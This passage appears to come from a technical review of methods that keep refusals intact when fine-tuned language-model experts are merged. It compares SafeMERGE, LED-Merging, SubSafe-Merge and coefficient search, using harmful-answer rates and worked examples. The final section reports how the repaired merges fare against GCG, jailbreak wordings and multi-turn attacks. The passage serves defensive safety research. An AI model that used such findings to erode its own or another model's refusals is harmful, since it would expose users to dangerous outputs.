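SafeMERGE had the lowest rate of answering harmful requests on three models and tied for the lowest on Llama-2. It also preserved the experts' mathematical accuracy, which fell by 0.4 points on Llama-2 and rose slightly on the others. The method of choosing layers mattered. When Djuhera and colleagues selected them by Euclidean distance instead, accuracy on Llama-3.1 fell from 78.2% to 42.1%, and the expert still answered 17.4% of the harmful requests.

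Training on school mathematics made all four models less safe, so ordinary fine-tuning can also reduce safety. Llama Guard, which judged the answers, tends to overcount harmful ones, but a second judge showed the same pattern. Three of the four repaired models were safer than the original chat model, presumably because the safety adapter added refusals. The main comparison doesn't measure how many of these refusals were unnecessary.

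The layer check can find layers that changed in unusual directions, but it can't tell whether a change along the safety directions helped or harmed safety. Reversing the sign of every entry in ΔW also reverses its projection, so the cosine similarity stays the same. A change that strengthens refusal therefore gets the same score as its exact opposite.

Each test repaired one expert and merged it only with the safety adapter. Merging several repaired experts would add the safety adapter several times. With the 70/30 mixture, seven repaired experts merged at full strength would contribute 2.1 times the safety adapter's full change in any layer repaired in all seven. The merged model might well refuse too much, so repaired experts need to be tested again when combined.

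### Giving each expert different weights

LED-Merging, the method of Ma, Liu and colleagues, tries to keep experts from changing the same weights. (LED stands for "location, election, disjoint".) It has three steps:

1. For each skill, including safety, score every weight by the size of the weight times the gradient of the error. This estimates how much the error would change without that weight.
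2. Do this in both the pretrained model and the expert, and select only weights that rank high in both.
3. If several experts have selected the same weight, remove it from all their selections. Add each expert's changes only at the weights it has left.

For example, if the safety expert selects weights 1, 3 and 4 and the mathematics expert selects 2, 4 and 5, the merge takes weights 1 and 3 from the safety expert and 2 and 5 from the mathematics expert. Weight 4, which both select, keeps its pretrained value. Ma, Liu and colleagues compared the top 20% of weights for each skill in Llama-3-8B and found that the selections for safety overlapped considerably with those for mathematics and code, especially in the attention layers.

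The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests answered harmfully, rounded to whole numbers.

| Models merged | Each model alone | Task arithmetic | TIES | LED-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B: chat, mathematics, code | 22, 42, 61 | 32 | 41 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B: chat, mathematics | 55, 46 | 56 | 62 | 16 |
| Llama 2 13B: chat, code | 28, 16 | 37 | 37 | 15 |
| Llama 2 13B: chat, mathematics, code | 28, 46, 16 | 35 | 38 | 4 |

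LED-Merging gave the safest merge in every row, but its merges lost considerable ability in mathematics. On school mathematics, the Llama 3 merge scored 52%, compared with 81% for the chat model alone. The Mistral merge scored 50%, the same as its chat model, while the mathematics expert scored 75%. The merge of three Llama 2 models scored 46%, compared with 52% for the chat model. The Mistral and Llama 2 merges were much safer than their chat models, but none of the three merges was noticeably better than its chat model at school mathematics.

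The third step seems to cause much of this. Without it, the Mistral merge scored 73% in mathematics but answered 63% of the harmful requests. Leaving out much of the mathematics expert would explain part of the gain in safety, but not why the merge was also safer than the chat model.

The Llama 2 pair of chat and code models comes closest so far to a case of two acceptable models producing an unacceptable merge. With plain addition, the merged model answered 37% of the harmful requests, more than either model alone. That is about 9 points more than the chat model, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 15, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the threshold had been 30%, both original models would have passed and the merged model would have failed.

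However, a model that answers 28% of harmful requests is hardly safe. Like the ordinary pairs described earlier, the two models also share a pretrained model that had no safety training. We don't know how often that model answers harmful requests, so the result may not carry over to the team's merge. The other rows all include at least one model that answers more than 40% of harmful requests, so they mainly test whether the method can keep an unsafe expert from making the merged model unsafe.

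### Projecting out the safety directions

SubSafe-Merge, which Ma, Shi and colleagues proposed in August 2026, uses the safety subspace described earlier, estimated from a copy of the base model with its refusals removed. Instead of using a task vector's overlap with this subspace only as a warning, the method removes the overlapping part:

merged weights = base weights + λ₁(τ₁ − Pτ₁) + λ₂(τ₂ − Pτ₂) + …

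Here Pτ is the part of τ inside the subspace. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the safety subspace is the single direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Expert A changes the weights by (2, 1).

1. Multiply the matching entries and add them: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Expert A moves the model 2 units along the safety direction.
2. Multiply the direction by 2, which gives (1.2, 1.6). This is the part inside the subspace.
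3. Subtract it from the expert's change: (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6).

The result is at right angles to the safety direction, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. In a real layer, the method does this for every column of the weight change, usually with eight directions.

Ma, Shi and colleagues took a model whose refusals had been removed and merged it into three base models at a coefficient of 0.6. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SubSafe-Merge reduced the static attack success rate from 46% to 18%, while accuracy on school mathematics stayed at 80%. The attack success rate fell from 31% to 18% on Llama and from 59% to 48% on Mistral, in each case to about the base model's rate.

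This is an easy test, however. On Qwen, 99.3% of the unsafe expert's squared weight change lay inside the subspace, so the projection removed nearly all of the change, leaving about 8% of its length. The result was almost the base model, so unsurprisingly it was as safe and as good at mathematics as the base model. The expert had no new skill to preserve. For an ordinary skill with an overlap of 0.001, the projection does almost nothing. Neither case shows that the method can remove harm from an expert while keeping a skill that the same expert learned.

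Experts with less overlap show the projection's limits more clearly. Merging an expert with an overlap of 0.32 produced a model that answered 62% of the harmful requests, and the projection reduced this only to 42%. Another expert had lost its refusals through further training and had an overlap of 0.001. The projection reduced the rate for its merge from 47% to 45%. As with the Alpaca adapter described earlier, the damage lay outside the subspace. All these experiments added only one expert to a base model.

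A developer can also use projection to keep experts from interfering with each other. Aharon and colleagues tried such a method in November 2026 on adapters that had passed their audit. It scored about 2 points higher than plain merging on school mathematics, while auditing the adapters first raised the same method's results by 11.1 points. They measured skill, not refusal, but the comparison suggests that a developer should look for defective adapters before trying a more elaborate merging method.

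### Why repairing each part can miss a fault in the sum

The example with two weights can also show how a repair of each expert leaves an unsafe merge. Let s be the distance that a change moves the model along the safety direction, (0.6, 0.8), and t the distance along the direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6). Suppose the refusal margin is

3 − 2s − t²

Expert A has s = 2 and t = 1, so its margin is −2 and it is unsafe. The projection sets s to 0 and raises the margin to 2. Expert B changes the weights by (0.8, −0.6), so it has s = 0 and t = 1. Its margin is already 2, and the projection leaves Expert B unchanged because its weight change has no overlap with the safety direction.

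| | s | t | Refusal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Base + A, after projection | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Base + B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Base + both, after projection | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Adding the separate effects predicts a margin of 1 for the merge, so the joint term is −2. Neither expert's score shows this, because the loss depends on t² and neither expert alone moves far enough for it to matter.

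When experts are merged by plain addition, projection prevents many small movements along the safety direction from adding up. Projecting each expert and then adding them gives the same result as adding them first and projecting the sum. Losses and interactions outside the subspace can still add up.

Giving each expert its own weights doesn't solve the problem either. In an earlier example, expert A changed only the weight u and expert B only v, but the merge failed because the margin contained the product uv. LED-Merging would detect no conflict between these experts. It prevents collisions at a single weight, but changes to different weights can still combine in later layers.

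SafeMERGE has a similar limitation, because it compares each expert's layers with the directions of safety training, not with the other experts. If every layer of two experts passed the check, the method would leave both adapters unchanged, and the result would be the same as a plain merge. These methods may still make interactions less likely by keeping the changes smaller or further from the refusal directions. How much this helps is unknown, since none of the studies reports a two-by-two test of experts that were each safe alone.

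### Choosing coefficients by testing the merge

Hammoud and colleagues proposed a method that scores the merged model itself. According to Ma, Shi and colleagues, it optimises each merge using synthetic safety data, with Llama Guard judging the answers to fixed prompts. In principle, the method can therefore respond to any failure that its data reveal, including one caused by an interaction between the experts.

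In the last example, the merge fails with both coefficients at 1. If the developer lowers both to 0.8, t falls from 2 to 1.6 and the margin becomes 3 − 1.6² = 0.44, so the merged model refuses. The developer could find this solution by testing several coefficients, without knowing why the full-strength merge failed. However, both skills are weaker at these settings, and the remaining margin is small.

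The developer has to repeat the search whenever an expert changes, so merging saves less compute. The search also fits the coefficients to the requests and judge it uses. If Llama Guard is the judge, the chosen merge may score well partly because Llama Guard wrongly rates some of its answers as safe. The developer therefore needs new requests for the final test, and preferably a different judge.

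This method is also the best suited to the team's problem, although its published test doesn't show whether it would work. Later papers describe the experiment as including a model that was already unsafe. If so, the search could have succeeded mostly by giving that model a low coefficient. When two experts are safe separately but unsafe together, there is no unsafe expert to reduce, so the search has to weaken one or both skills.

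### Whether the repairs survive attacks

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from tests with fixed harmful requests. Ma, Shi and colleagues found the same limitation across earlier work on safety-aware merging. They name one exception, EnchTable, a 2026 method for transferring safety training to fine-tuned models. Its developers also report tests with dynamic attacks.

Their comparison is the most informative so far. They merged the Qwen model with an expert whose refusals had been removed, then repaired the merge either with SubSafe-Merge or by deleting the expert's changes in every layer that overlapped strongly with the safety subspace. They call the second method SafeMERGE, but the original SafeMERGE uses a different test to choose layers and blends in a safety adapter instead of deleting changes. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

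| Model | Plain requests | GCG | Jailbreak wordings | Conversation over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.5 | 48 | 76 | 20 |
| Plain merge | 46.0 | 54 | 72 | 14 |
| SubSafe-Merge | 18.2 | 36 | 76 | 16 |
| Unsafe layers deleted | 16.5 | 24 | 74 | – |

Both repairs eliminated the damage on plain requests. The base model was already so easy to attack with the jailbreak wordings that the unsafe merge did no worse, so there was no damage to repair. A developer who looked only at the first column would see a large improvement that someone using a stock jailbreak would not notice.

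The repairs look better against GCG, and deleting layers seems to work best. But each rate comes from only 50 requests. The two repaired models differed on 18 of these, 12 in favour of deleting layers and 6 against, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Ma, Shi and colleagues also doubt that a merge could be twice as robust as its own base model. They think deleting the changes to 57 of 339 layers probably just made GCG's search harder, since the advantage disappeared with the jailbreak wordings. The multi-turn attacks used a small model as the attacker, so their low rates are weak evidence of how the merge would withstand a stronger one.

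The repair's effect on GCG attacks depended heavily on how well the base model resisted them. On Llama, which resists GCG fairly well, SubSafe-Merge reduced the attack's success rate from 34% to 16%, compared with 22% for the base model. On Mistral, the rate fell only from 68% to 66%, although plain requests had suggested a full recovery. On Qwen, for the expert with an overlap of 0.32, the projection lowered the static rate by 20 points, but the GCG rate rose from 50% to 54%.
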